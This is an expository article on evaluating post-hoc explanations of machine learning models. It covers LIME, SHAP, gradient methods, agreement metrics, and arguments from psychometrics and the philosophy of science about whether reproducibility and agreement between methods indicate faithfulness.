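# Reproducibility and cross-method agreement as criteria for trustworthy explanations of machine learning models

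## Post-hoc explanations and how they are compared

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine learning model's output or behaviour, produced after training by a separate procedure. Many models combine too many learned parameters for anyone to read the reasons for a decision directly from them, so post-hoc explanations are used instead. A common form is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. There is usually no known correct answer to compare the scores with. Practitioners and researchers therefore check instead whether the scores stay the same when they rerun the procedure or use a different one. How far either kind of agreement indicates accuracy is disputed.

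*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a refused loan. A classifier trained on a German credit dataset rejects an applicant, Alice, with high confidence. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the most important features. A second run of the same pipeline on the same model and application gives the same prediction but ranks savings status, checking account status and credit history highest. The advice Alice gets about what to change before reapplying therefore depends on which run the bank kept.

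In the United States such a list can have legal weight, because a creditor that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that under the official interpretation the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the statutory duty and the official interpretation still stand. At most one of Alice's two lists can be the right top three under any single definition of importance, unless there are ties.

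### How the methods produce scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which requires only the ability to query the model. LIME represents the input as a row of on-off switches, one for each word of a text or patch of an image. It switches off random subsets and queries the model on each altered copy. It weights each copy by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the copy's distance from the original and $\sigma$ is a width the user sets, so the nearest copies count most. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results and uses the coefficients as the scores. LIME assumes that a complicated function is nearly linear close to any one point. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where this assumption fails, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

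LIME's explanations can vary between runs because each run draws a different random set of altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of how it weights the copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes the explanation LIME computes from a finite sample from its expected explanation, which replaces the sample average with an expectation over the whole distribution of copies. An explainer's target quantity is exactly what it would return with unlimited computation, and for LIME this is the expected explanation. The target also depends on the explainer's settings. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, who applied LIME to scanned pages in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), argue that changing how the page is cut into patches changes the explanation problem itself.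 For this reason, "explainer" here means a procedure together with its settings.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. The features are the team and the model's output is the winnings. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the others take values from background data, a collection of reference examples such as rows of the training set. The score of feature $i$, out of $d$ features, is the change in $v$ when that feature joins, averaged over all the orders in which features can join:

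$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output for this applicant and the average output over the background data. Lundberg and Lee's definition conditions on the values of the present features, so filling in the absent features without regard to the present ones is an approximation. This approximation can create combinations of values that no real applicant has.

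The sum has $2^{d-1}$ terms for each feature, or 32,768 for the sixteen features of Alice's application, so practical versions use sampling. Kernel SHAP queries the model on a limited number of feature subsets and estimates the Shapley values by weighted linear regression. It is in effect LIME with different weights, which matters when interpreting agreement between the two methods. SHAP results can vary with the random choice of both subsets and background rows. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background rows and at most 1,024 subsets. That limit covers every subset in a table of ten features or fewer, but under 2 per cent of the 65,536 subsets in Alice's case. Changing the background rows also changes $v$, so a rerun with new rows estimates a slightly different quantity.

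Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) scored each pixel of an image by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in the pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. The method has no random step, so a second run returns the same scores. Reproducible scores can still miss a feature that matters, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) showed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the one-feature function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient gives the only feature a score of zero.

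Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. The method accumulates gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. For any number of features, the scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral, and if the points are evenly spaced, this involves no randomness either. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the choice of baseline as an unsolved research question.

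The methods can still disagree when chance is removed. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between these points, along which $x_1$ is always the smaller value, and attributes the entire rise to $x_1$. The Shapley calculation switches the features on one at a time. Switching on the first changes nothing, because the other is still 0, so the second gets credit for the full change of 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half. Both answers are exact, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

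### Faithfulness and plausibility

The accuracy of an explanation is called faithfulness, which Shanklin and colleagues define as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" for much the same thing, a match with the model's behaviour near the input. Faithfulness is judged against the model rather than the world, so if a model refuses loans on grounds unrelated to repayment, a faithful explanation identifies those grounds.

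Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, and it can diverge completely from faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts, yet the LIME explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Nobody would accept these words as evidence about religion, but they are a credible account of the classifier, since "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The mismatch is easier to miss when an evaluator checks whether an image explanation falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. The evaluator will penalise the explanation for highlighting the background even where the network does use it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the leaf under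 a cabbage butterfly as a likely case. Lundberg and Lee's finding that SHAP fits human intuition better than earlier methods is also mainly evidence of plausibility.

One can check an explanation's faithfulness directly when the model is simple. If the model is linear and its features are independent, the exact SHAP score of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, and an explainer's output can be compared with that score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that in most applications the true importances are not available. An alternative is to delete the features with the highest scores and see whether the model's output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output may fall simply because an image with deleted pixels may be unlike anything in the network's training data.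 They could not think of an empirical test that separated the artefacts of deletion from faults in the model or the attribution method.

Judging an explanation's accuracy is also conceptually difficult, because it requires knowing what the explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of scores does not specify that claim. A score of 0.40 for income might mean that the output would drop by 0.40 without the income figure, or only that income ranks above the other features. This ambiguity is one reason researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness.

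### What varies and what stays fixed

When two explanations differ, the meaning of the difference depends on what changed between them.

| Comparison | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run reproducibility | The explainer's random draws | Model, input, method and settings |
| Retraining stability | The trained model, through a new seed or data sample | Task, type of model, input, explanation method |
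| Cross-method agreement | The explainer | Model, input |
| Similarity under small input changes | The input, slightly | Model, explainer |

A run-to-run comparison uses the same model each time, so any difference comes from the explainer. For this reason, a catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, treats this check as necessary only for nondeterministic methods. Plain gradients are deterministic, so they pass automatically, even at $x=2$ in the example above, where they are useless.

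Retraining can also change explanations, because two models can predict equally well while relying on different features. Two different explanations may then both be faithful, each to its own model. A bank that reruns its whole pipeline, including training, mixes variation from retraining with variation from the explainer. To compare the two, Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for training and for choosing background rows. The separation was incomplete because Kernel SHAP's seed setting does not control all of its internal randomness when it samples subsets.

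Tests of cross-method agreement compare explanations of the same model, but the methods may measure different quantities. For example, if a linear model gives income a weight of 0.5, the plain gradient for income is 0.5 for every applicant. The SHAP score is the weight times the deviation from average income, so it is zero for an applicant whose income is exactly average. Both values are correct because the gradient measures how the output would respond to a change in income, while SHAP measures what this applicant's income contributed relative to a typical one.

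Similarity of explanations under small input changes is a fourth, separate property. An explainer without random steps can return identical scores on every run but quite different scores for two nearly identical applicants. This difference is a fault if the model behaves similarly for both applicants, but if the model's behaviour changes sharply between them, a faithful explanation must change too.

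Papers on explanation methods use the same terms for different properties. Telnoff and colleagues call run-to-run reproducibility "consistency". For Lundberg and Lee, consistency is an axiom that compares two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in the other, regardless of the other features, its score in the first model must not be lower. Krishna and colleagues use "consistent explanations" to mean agreement across methods. "Robust", in Ribeiro and colleagues' remark on LIME, concerns sampling noise, whereas "robustness" elsewhere often refers to small changes in the input, and "stability" is used for nearly everything in the table. Hwang and colleagues' term, "explanation multiplicity", covers both repeated runs and retraining. Interpreting a result about "stable" explanations therefore requires knowing what the experimenters varied.

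### Measures of agreement

To see how similar two explanations are, suppose that explanations A and B concern the same loan application and that positive scores count towards approval. Scores are ranked by absolute value.

| Feature | Score in A | Rank in A | Score in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.30 | 2 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Age | 0.10 | 3 | −0.04 | 4 |
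| Tenure | 0.05 | 4 | 0.03 | 5 |
| Savings | 0.02 | 5 | 0.12 | 3 |

Several common measures use only the $k$ features with the largest scores. Krishna and colleagues, who based their measures on interviews with data scientists, define top-$k$ feature agreement as the number of features that appear in both top-$k$ sets, divided by $k$. With $k=3$, A has income, debt and age while B has debt, income and savings, so the agreement is 2/3. Top-$k$ rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Here it is 0, because income and debt are swapped. Top-$k$ sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both lists, and here it is 2/3. A stricter version requires both position and sign to match.

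The Jaccard distance also compares the two sets, but it divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set, then subtracts the result from one. Here, that is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. It gives the same information as feature agreement on a different scale, and for $k=3$ it can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The distance between Alice's two lists is 1.

Rank correlations use the whole ordering. Spearman's coefficient starts from the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each feature:

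$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Savings moves by two places and each of the other four features by one, so the squared differences sum to 8, and with $n=5$ Spearman's coefficient is $1-48/120=0.6$. Kendall's coefficient compares the order of each pair of features. Of the ten pairs, A and B put seven in the same order and three in opposite orders (income and debt, age and savings, tenure and savings), which gives $(7-3)/10=0.4$. Krishna and colleagues call the share of pairs in the same order, here 0.7, pairwise rank agreement. Both coefficients run from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, and neither gives extra weight to the top of the list. To do that, Hwang and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, which averages the overlap of the top one, the top two and so on, with larger weights near the top. With their weights, A and B score 0.73 out of 1.

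The Euclidean distance compares the scores themselves rather than their ranks. It is the square root of the summed squared differences, here $\sqrt{0.0425}$, or about 0.21. It makes sense for comparing two runs of one explainer but is doubtful between methods, because a LIME score is the slope of a fitted line while SHAP scores are shares of the output. Nearly all of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed considered the two not directly comparable. If every score in B were ten times as large, all the rank measures would stay the same, but the Euclidean distance would rise to more than 4.

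Within one method, the Euclidean distance has a different weakness: it can be small even when the top features change. Let C be a copy of A in which age has fallen from 0.10 to 0.07 and tenure has risen from 0.05 to 0.08. The distance from A to C is only 0.04, a fifth of the distance from A to B, but tenure has replaced age in the top three, so the Jaccard distance is 0.5, as it was for B. Hwang and colleagues found this pattern in their repeated runs of SHAP, where the leading features changed substantially despite small Euclidean distances. The Euclidean distance would mislead someone who reads only the top three names, whereas someone who reads the values would be misled by the Jaccard distance, since C is practically the same as A.

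So the question whether A and B agree has no single answer. A reader who wants the two most important features in any order gets the same pair from both. A reader who wants the single most important one gets income from A and debt from B. If the bank reports only what counted against the applicant, A yields debt alone and B yields debt followed by age, so that the two explanations now share their leading reason after all. The choice of $k$ matters about as much as the choice of measure:

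| Measure | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard distance | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Feature agreement expected from random picks | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |

The last row shows that high overlap can mean little when a dataset has few features. Two random choices of $k$ features out of $n$ overlap on average in a share $k/n$, so an agreement of 0.67 at $k=3$ is barely better than chance, and 0.75 at $k=4$ is slightly worse. Krishna and colleagues report some of their comparisons for the top five of seven features, where random picks would already score 0.71. Rank correlations average zero under random ordering, but with five features, 21 of the 120 possible orderings still reach a Spearman coefficient of 0.6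 or more.

Agreement across several runs is usually summarized by comparing every pair of runs. Telnoff and colleagues report the mean Spearman coefficient over all pairs of LIME runs. Hwang and colleagues ran each explanation five times and counted how many of the ten pairwise distances exceeded a reference level. For the ranking measures, they derived that level from artificial rankings that vary randomly around a common order, and they describe it as a yardstick rather than a significance test.

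## Arguments from measurement theory and the philosophy of science

Psychologists also rely on agreement when they measure things they can't observe directly, such as honesty or intelligence. A test is reliable if a person who takes it twice gets about the same score, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For explainers, run-to-run reproducibility corresponds to reliability, and faithfulness corresponds to validity. There is an argument in psychometrics that a test must be reliable to be valid.

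### Reliability as a limit on validity

Classical test theory writes an observed score as $X=T+E$, where $T$ is the average that endless repetitions would give and $E$ is random error. The reliability $r$ is the share of the variance of $X$ that comes from $T$, and it equals the correlation between two repetitions. For an explainer, $X$ is a feature's score in one run and $E$ is the effect of that run's random draws. Let $Y$ be the feature's true importance, under whatever definition is the right one. The random draws have nothing to do with $Y$, so

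$$\mathrm{corr}(X,Y)=\sqrt{r}\;\mathrm{corr}(T,Y)\le\sqrt{r}$$

If the scores from two runs correlate at 0.36, the scores from either run can correlate with the true importances at no more than 0.6. If they correlate at 0.81, the limit is 0.9. The argument is strong because it requires no knowledge of the true importances. A bank that gets nearly unrelated scores from two runs can conclude that a single run is a poor guide to its model, even if nobody has settled what "importance" means.

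However, the formula allows a reliability of 1 with any value of $\mathrm{corr}(T,Y)$, including zero, as with the plain gradient that misses a function's only feature. Averaging many runs does not reduce this kind of error, because it brings $r$ closer to 1 but leaves $\mathrm{corr}(T,Y)$ unchanged.

The statistician Bin Yu has similarly argued that stability is a minimum requirement for any data-driven finding. A finding should survive reasonable changes to the data and to the analyst's modelling choices, since otherwise it may reflect those choices. This requirement covers retraining stability as well as run-to-run reproducibility, but it too is necessary rather than sufficient.

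### Agreement between different methods

Repeating a test cannot show that it measures the right thing, so psychologists also compare different tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability and validity as parts of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by maximally similar methods, while agreement between maximally different methods is evidence of validity. Agreement between two runs of Kernel SHAP with different seeds is therefore a matter of reliability. Kernel SHAP is in effect LIME with different weights, so agreement between the two is closer to reliability than one might expect from their different names. Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients have less in common, so their agreement is better evidence of validity.

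Agreement between different methods is called convergent validity. A 1934 study of schoolchildren shows why reliability cannot replace it. The children rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings had reliabilities of about 0.8. But a child's courtesy rating correlated at 0.74 with the same child's honesty rating, and at only 0.13 with the child's courtesy score on the word-association test. The ratings therefore depended far more on the method than on the trait. Campbell and Fiske call the method's influence "method variance", and hold that a researcher with only one method cannot separate it from the influence of the trait.

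High correlations can also count against a test. A measure has discriminant validity if it does not correlate too highly with measures of other things. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of "social intelligence" together with a test of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske's arrangement of his results shows that three subtests of social intelligence correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and with mental alertness subtests of a different format at 0.29 to 0.40, so the supposed new trait was not separate from the old one.

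For explainers, a second case can serve as the second trait. Suppose that SHAP and LIME give similar rankings for Alice, with a correlation of 0.80. If SHAP's ranking for Alice also correlates at 0.75 with LIME's ranking for an applicant whom the model approves, very little of the agreement is specific to Alice. The two methods may be producing much the same ranking for everyone, either because the model weighs the features similarly for everyone or because the methods share a bias.

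Disagreement between methods is also ambiguous. Campbell and Fiske list several possible reasons for it: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The last clearly occurs with attribution methods, where the plain gradient and SHAP can disagree and both be right because they estimate different quantities. Disagreement therefore shows that at least one explanation is wrong only if both methods estimate the same quantity. Some researchers also object that several rankings may be equally faithful.

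### Robustness analysis

Philosophers of science discuss agreement between methods as "robustness analysis", and the best-known version comes from the biologist Richard Levins. Every mathematical model of an animal population makes false simplifications, and it is often unclear whether a result depends on them. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) therefore proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a biological assumption. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result all the models imply is relatively free of the details of any one of them.

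A standard example concerns pesticides that kill both predators and their prey. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, starts from a simple model in which the ratio of the average predator population to the average prey population is

$$\rho=\frac{rb}{m}$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $b$ is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and $m$ is the death rate of the predators. The pesticide lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so $\rho$ falls and the prey gain relative to the predators. The result still holds when Weisberg adds a limit on the prey population, and when he adds a limit on how much each predator can catch. The simple model also predicts that the two populations oscillate for ever, but that prediction fails after a slight change to the equations, so only the effect of the pesticide is robust.

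The philosopher William Wimsatt, whom Weisberg quotes, saw all such procedures as ways to distinguish the real from the illusory. The reasoning is that agreement between different routes to a conclusion would be a strange coincidence if the conclusion were false. This argument looks powerful when applied to explanations. Two explainers that each picked three of Alice's sixteen features at random would pick the same three only once in 560 times. If SHAP and a gradient method do pick the same three, something other than chance must explain the agreement, and the obvious candidate is the model they both explain.

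Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, reject the inference from robustness to truth. As Weisberg reconstructs their argument, a theorist who compares several models may know that at least one is true, know that all are false, or know neither. In the first case, any implication the models share must be true. In the other two, which are the usual ones, their agreement is no evidence that the implication is true. Explainers are in much the same position. If LIME's assumption of local linearity and Kernel SHAP's way of filling in absent features both fail for a given model, any agreement between the two methods rests on false assumptions.

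Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answers that models are partly true and partly false, and that the argument applies to their parts. Let $C$ be the core that all the models share and $V_1, V_2, \dots$ the parts that vary. If $C$ together with each $V_i$ implies the result $R$, and the $V_i$ cover all the admissible alternatives, then $C$ implies $R$ by itself. $C$ still needs support from observation. Weisberg similarly concludes that robustness analysis identifies results worth believing, but that their support comes from evidence that the shared mathematics can represent real populations.

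This is a good defence of Levins's practice, but it is less reassuring for users of explainers. Agreement suggests that a result does not depend on the assumptions on which the methods differ, but it does not test the assumptions they share. If LIME and Kernel SHAP both rank income first, the ranking probably does not depend on how each method weights the altered copies. It may still depend on the copies themselves, which in both methods can describe applicants who could not exist.

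Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, distinguishes measuring instruments from models. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes the readings. The truth of a biological conclusion does not cause models to imply it in this way, so it would not explain why several models agree. An explainer resembles a scale because the trained model's responses cause its scores, but like Levins's models it passes those responses through false simplifications. The coincidence argument is therefore stronger for explainers than for population models, though Harris notes that even for scales it works only if they share no systematic error.

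Such errors can persist across many different methods. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes the mesosome, a structure that biologists of the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found inside bacteria. It appeared under electron and light microscopes, in bacteria prepared in several ways, and apparently in living cells under a special stain. Biochemists purified it and tested it in several species. New ways of preparing the bacteria later helped convince most scientists that it was an artefact.

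### Schuster and Boge's criteria

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn these ideas into formal conditions on explanations. They distinguish explanatory robustness, which is agreement between different methods, from explanation method robustness, which is the orderly behaviour of a single method across cases. Each has a convergent part and a discriminant part, and they cite Campbell and Fiske for the discriminant part.

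Let $z_i$ be an input together with the model's output for it, and let $X(z_i)$ and $\hat X(z_i)$ be the explanations that two methods give. Explanatory robustness requires that

$$d\bigl(X(z_i),\phi(\hat X(z_i))\bigr)<\varepsilon$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j)>\gamma\;\Rightarrow\;d\bigl(X(z_i),\phi(\hat X(z_j))\bigr)>\epsilon$$

where $d$ is a distance between explanations, $d'$ is a distance between cases, and $\phi$ converts one method's output into a form comparable with the other's, for example by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. The upper line says that the two methods must explain the same case alike. The lower line says that one method's explanation of a case must differ from the other method's explanation of a clearly different case. All the methods must also have the same explanatory goal.

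Explanation method robustness has the same structure within one method:

$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr)<\delta$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon'\;\Rightarrow\;d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr)>\delta'$$

An explanation method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. The first requirement, the convergent condition, concerns small changes of input, so run-to-run reproducibility is only its limiting case, in which $z_i$ and $z_j$ are identical. A failure may come from the model rather than the explanation method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, observes that a robust explanation requires a robust model.

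The discriminant conditions exclude methods whose explanations agree even when they should differ. An explainer that ranks income first for every applicant and every model is perfectly reproducible, gives similar cases similar explanations, and agrees completely with any other explainer that does the same. Schuster and Boge point to a published example in which a method produced almost identical saliency maps (images that show each pixel's score) for two very different predictions. They also warn that a method that ignores differences in output could give the same explanation for an image and a very slightly altered copy even though the alteration changed the model's prediction, which would hide a weakness of the model.

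Schuster and Boge would first establish explanation method robustness for each method and only then compare the methods. They consider neither robustness nor agreement sufficient alone, because methods may agree by chance, and methods that are individually robust may still contradict one another.

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still have nothing to do with the model. For example, an explainer could score each feature by how far the applicant's value lies from the average, without ever querying the model. Similar applicants would get similar scores, different applicants would get different ones, and a second explainer built on the same idea would agree with the first. Changing the model would expose the fault. Schuster and Boge's parallel "global" conditions cover this case by requiring that similar models get similar explanations and different models get different ones.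 They note that most saliency maps in one experiment failed the second of these conditions, since the maps for trained networks looked strikingly like those for untrained networks with random weights.

A faithful explanation can also fail the conditions. The plain gradient of a linear model, for instance, correctly gives identical explanations for very different applicants. To allow for exceptions, Schuster and Boge relax the discriminant conditions, requiring only that different cases be unlikely to get similar explanations. The linear model's gradient still fails, because it gives every case the same explanation. Schuster and Boge would let the tolerance vary where users know of exceptions, but that requires knowing something about how the model works.

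Comparing whole models raises a similar difficulty. Schuster and Boge suggest measuring the distance between two models by how much their output distributions differ. But two retrained models can have similar outputs while relying on different features. A faithful explainer would then give them different explanations, breaking the rule that similar models get similar explanations. A better distance would have to reflect which features each model uses, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

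### Whether other checks exist

Schuster and Boge claim that consistency is "in general the only available means for increasing the trustworthiness of explanations". They argue this because no one has solved the problem of lacking a correct answer to check explanations against. Their claim is close to true for a single explanation of a complicated model in use.

The claim is too strong if it is meant to cover all evidence. Researchers can build models whose workings they know and test whether an explainer recovers them. Success supports the method, even if it does not verify any particular explanation of another model. Deleting the top-ranked features also tests an explanation against the model rather than against another explanation, although the unnatural inputs this can create raise doubts about the test. Schuster and Boge themselves mention benchmark studies with known correct explanations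 as a way to validate their criteria. The discriminant conditions also go beyond consistency, since they require a judgement about which explanations should differ.

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) treats the two kinds of evidence as separate quantities. The auditor computes a robustness score $R$, which is high if small random changes to the input barely alter the explanation, and a separate fidelity score $F$. The two combine into a trust score:

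$$T=\alpha R+\beta F,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

Separating robustness from fidelity is sensible, but adding the two scores fits poorly with the psychometric argument. With equal weights, an explainer that scores 1 for robustness and 0.2 for fidelity gets the same 0.6 as one that scores 0.6 for both. An explainer that returns the same list for everybody would get the maximum robustness score. If reliability is a precondition of validity, low robustness should disqualify an explanation, and high robustness should not make up for a lack of fidelity.

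Schuster and Boge describe their study as purely conceptual and concede that the experiments they cite show only that failing to meet their criteria impairs trustworthiness. They leave it to future empirical work to determine how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with credible results. Their argument therefore gives good reason to distrust inconsistent explanations, but does not establish how much confidence a consistent one deserves.

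### How agreement changes the probability of being right

The size of that confidence depends on how the methods go wrong, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose that a model has five features, that one of them is the right answer to the question which matters most, and that each of two methods names it with probability $p$. Let $q_j$ be the probability that a method names wrong feature $j$. In a share $s$ of cases the methods share one draw, meaning that a single random outcome decides both answers. In the rest they answer independently. The probability that they are right, given that they agree, is

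$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{sp+(1-s)p^2}{s+(1-s)\bigl(p^2+\sum_j q_j^2\bigr)}$$

If $p=0.7$ and errors are spread evenly, a method names each of the four wrong features with probability 0.075. Two independent methods are both right in 49 per cent of cases and name the same wrong feature in 2.25 per cent. If they agree, the probability that they are right therefore rises from 0.7 to $0.49/0.5125$, or about 0.96. The other rows of the table change one or more of these assumptions.

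| Probability that each method is right | Where the errors fall | Cases with a shared draw | How often the methods agree | Probability of being right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Evenly on four features | None | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | Evenly on four features | Half | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | Evenly on four features | All | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | All on one decoy | None | 0.58 | 0.84 |
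| 0.3 | Evenly on four features | None | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | All on one decoy | None | 0.58 | 0.16 |

Methods that share more agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. Methods that always share a draw, such as two that are algebraically equivalent, always agree, and their agreement leaves the probability at 0.7. A high rate of agreement in an experiment can therefore be a sign of dependence, and does not by itself support the explanations.

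In the two rows with a decoy, every error falls on the same wrong feature. The methods agree in 58 per cent of cases in both rows, so nobody could tell the rows apart from the explanations alone. But when the methods agree, they are right 84 per cent of the time in one row and 16 per cent in the other. With a decoy, agreement between independent methods makes an answer more likely to be correct only if each method is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, agreement makes the answer less likely to be correct. If errors are spread evenly over the four wrong features, agreement helps whenever each method is right more than 20 per cent of the time, the rate for a random guess.

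The decoy also explains why different random seeds offer little protection. Two runs of one explainer can use separate random draws, but if the explainer's target quantity ranks the wrong feature first, both runs will tend towards that feature. More reruns then strengthen the agreement on the wrong feature.

Stegenga and Menon give the general rule behind these figures. They show that the relevant property is independence conditional on the hypothesis, which means that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one piece of evidence gives no further information about the other. It is not sufficient for lines of evidence to rest on different materials, assumptions or theories, as many philosophers ask. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Under conditional independence, the ratios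 of two pieces of evidence multiply. If each piece favours the hypothesis, both ratios exceed one and their product is larger than either. In the last row of the table, the methods are independent but each is misleading. Each names the right feature with probability 0.3 and the decoy with probability 0.7, so its ratio is $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43, and the product of the two ratios is about 0.18.

Explainers that share no code can still fail the independence condition if they find the same cases difficult. Suppose that two methods are always right for the half of applicants whose cases are easy. For the other half, two features are strongly correlated, and each method independently selects the right one with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.6. Each method is then right 70 per cent of the time overall. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.76, compared with 0.84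 if their errors were independent across all applicants. Among the hard cases alone, the figure is 0.31, so agreement there usually points to the wrong feature, which an average over all applicants hides.

The independence required of explainers is therefore independence of their errors. Among cases of similar difficulty with the same right answer, knowing that one method has named a particular wrong feature must not help to predict what the other will name. The two methods must also aim at the same target quantity, and each must be more likely to name a feature when it is the right one than when it is not. Differences in algorithm, such as querying the model in one method and using its gradients in the other, make independent errors more plausible but do not establish them. Stegenga and Menon accept a shared assumption if it is so well established that nobody seriously doubts it, but the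 common ways of filling in absent features are not that well established. Testing whether two explainers' errors are independent requires cases in which the right answer is known, so that the errors can be observed.

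## Mathematical results on agreement and error

The probabilities in the last calculation apply to explanations that name a single feature. Most explanations are lists of scores, which can be wrong by different amounts. Two statistical identities relate the size of this error to the disagreement between runs and between methods. Both assume that there is one correct list and that every explanation uses the same units as that list.

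### Visible and hidden error

Let $a$ be the correct list of scores for one model and one input, let $X$ be the list that a single run of an explainer returns, and let $m$ be the average of $X$ over endless runs. The error of a run is the squared Euclidean distance $\|X-a\|^2$. Writing $X-a$ as $(X-m)+(m-a)$ and expanding the square gives

$$\|X-a\|^2=\|X-m\|^2+\|m-a\|^2+2\,(X-m)\cdot(m-a)$$

The difference $m-a$ is the same in every run, while $X-m$ averages zero over runs. The last term therefore averages zero as well, which leaves

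$$\mathbb E\|X-a\|^2=\underbrace{\|m-a\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\|X-m\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

An auditor can estimate an explainer's variance from repeated runs, but not its bias. The difference between two runs does not contain $a$, and its expected square is twice the variance, so halving the average squared difference between pairs of runs gives an estimate of the variance. Suppose the correct scores for income and debt are $(0.5, 0.3)$. An explainer whose runs scatter around these values with a variance of 0.02 has an expected squared error of 0.02. An explainer that returns $(0.7, 0.1)$ every time is perfectly reproducible, but its squared error is $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$, four times as large.

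The bias has two sources. With few samples per run, $m$ may differ somewhat from the explainer's target quantity, though this gap usually shrinks as each run uses more samples. The target quantity may also differ from $a$, and more computation does not reduce that difference. Averaging $n$ independent runs divides the variance by $n$ but leaves the bias unchanged.

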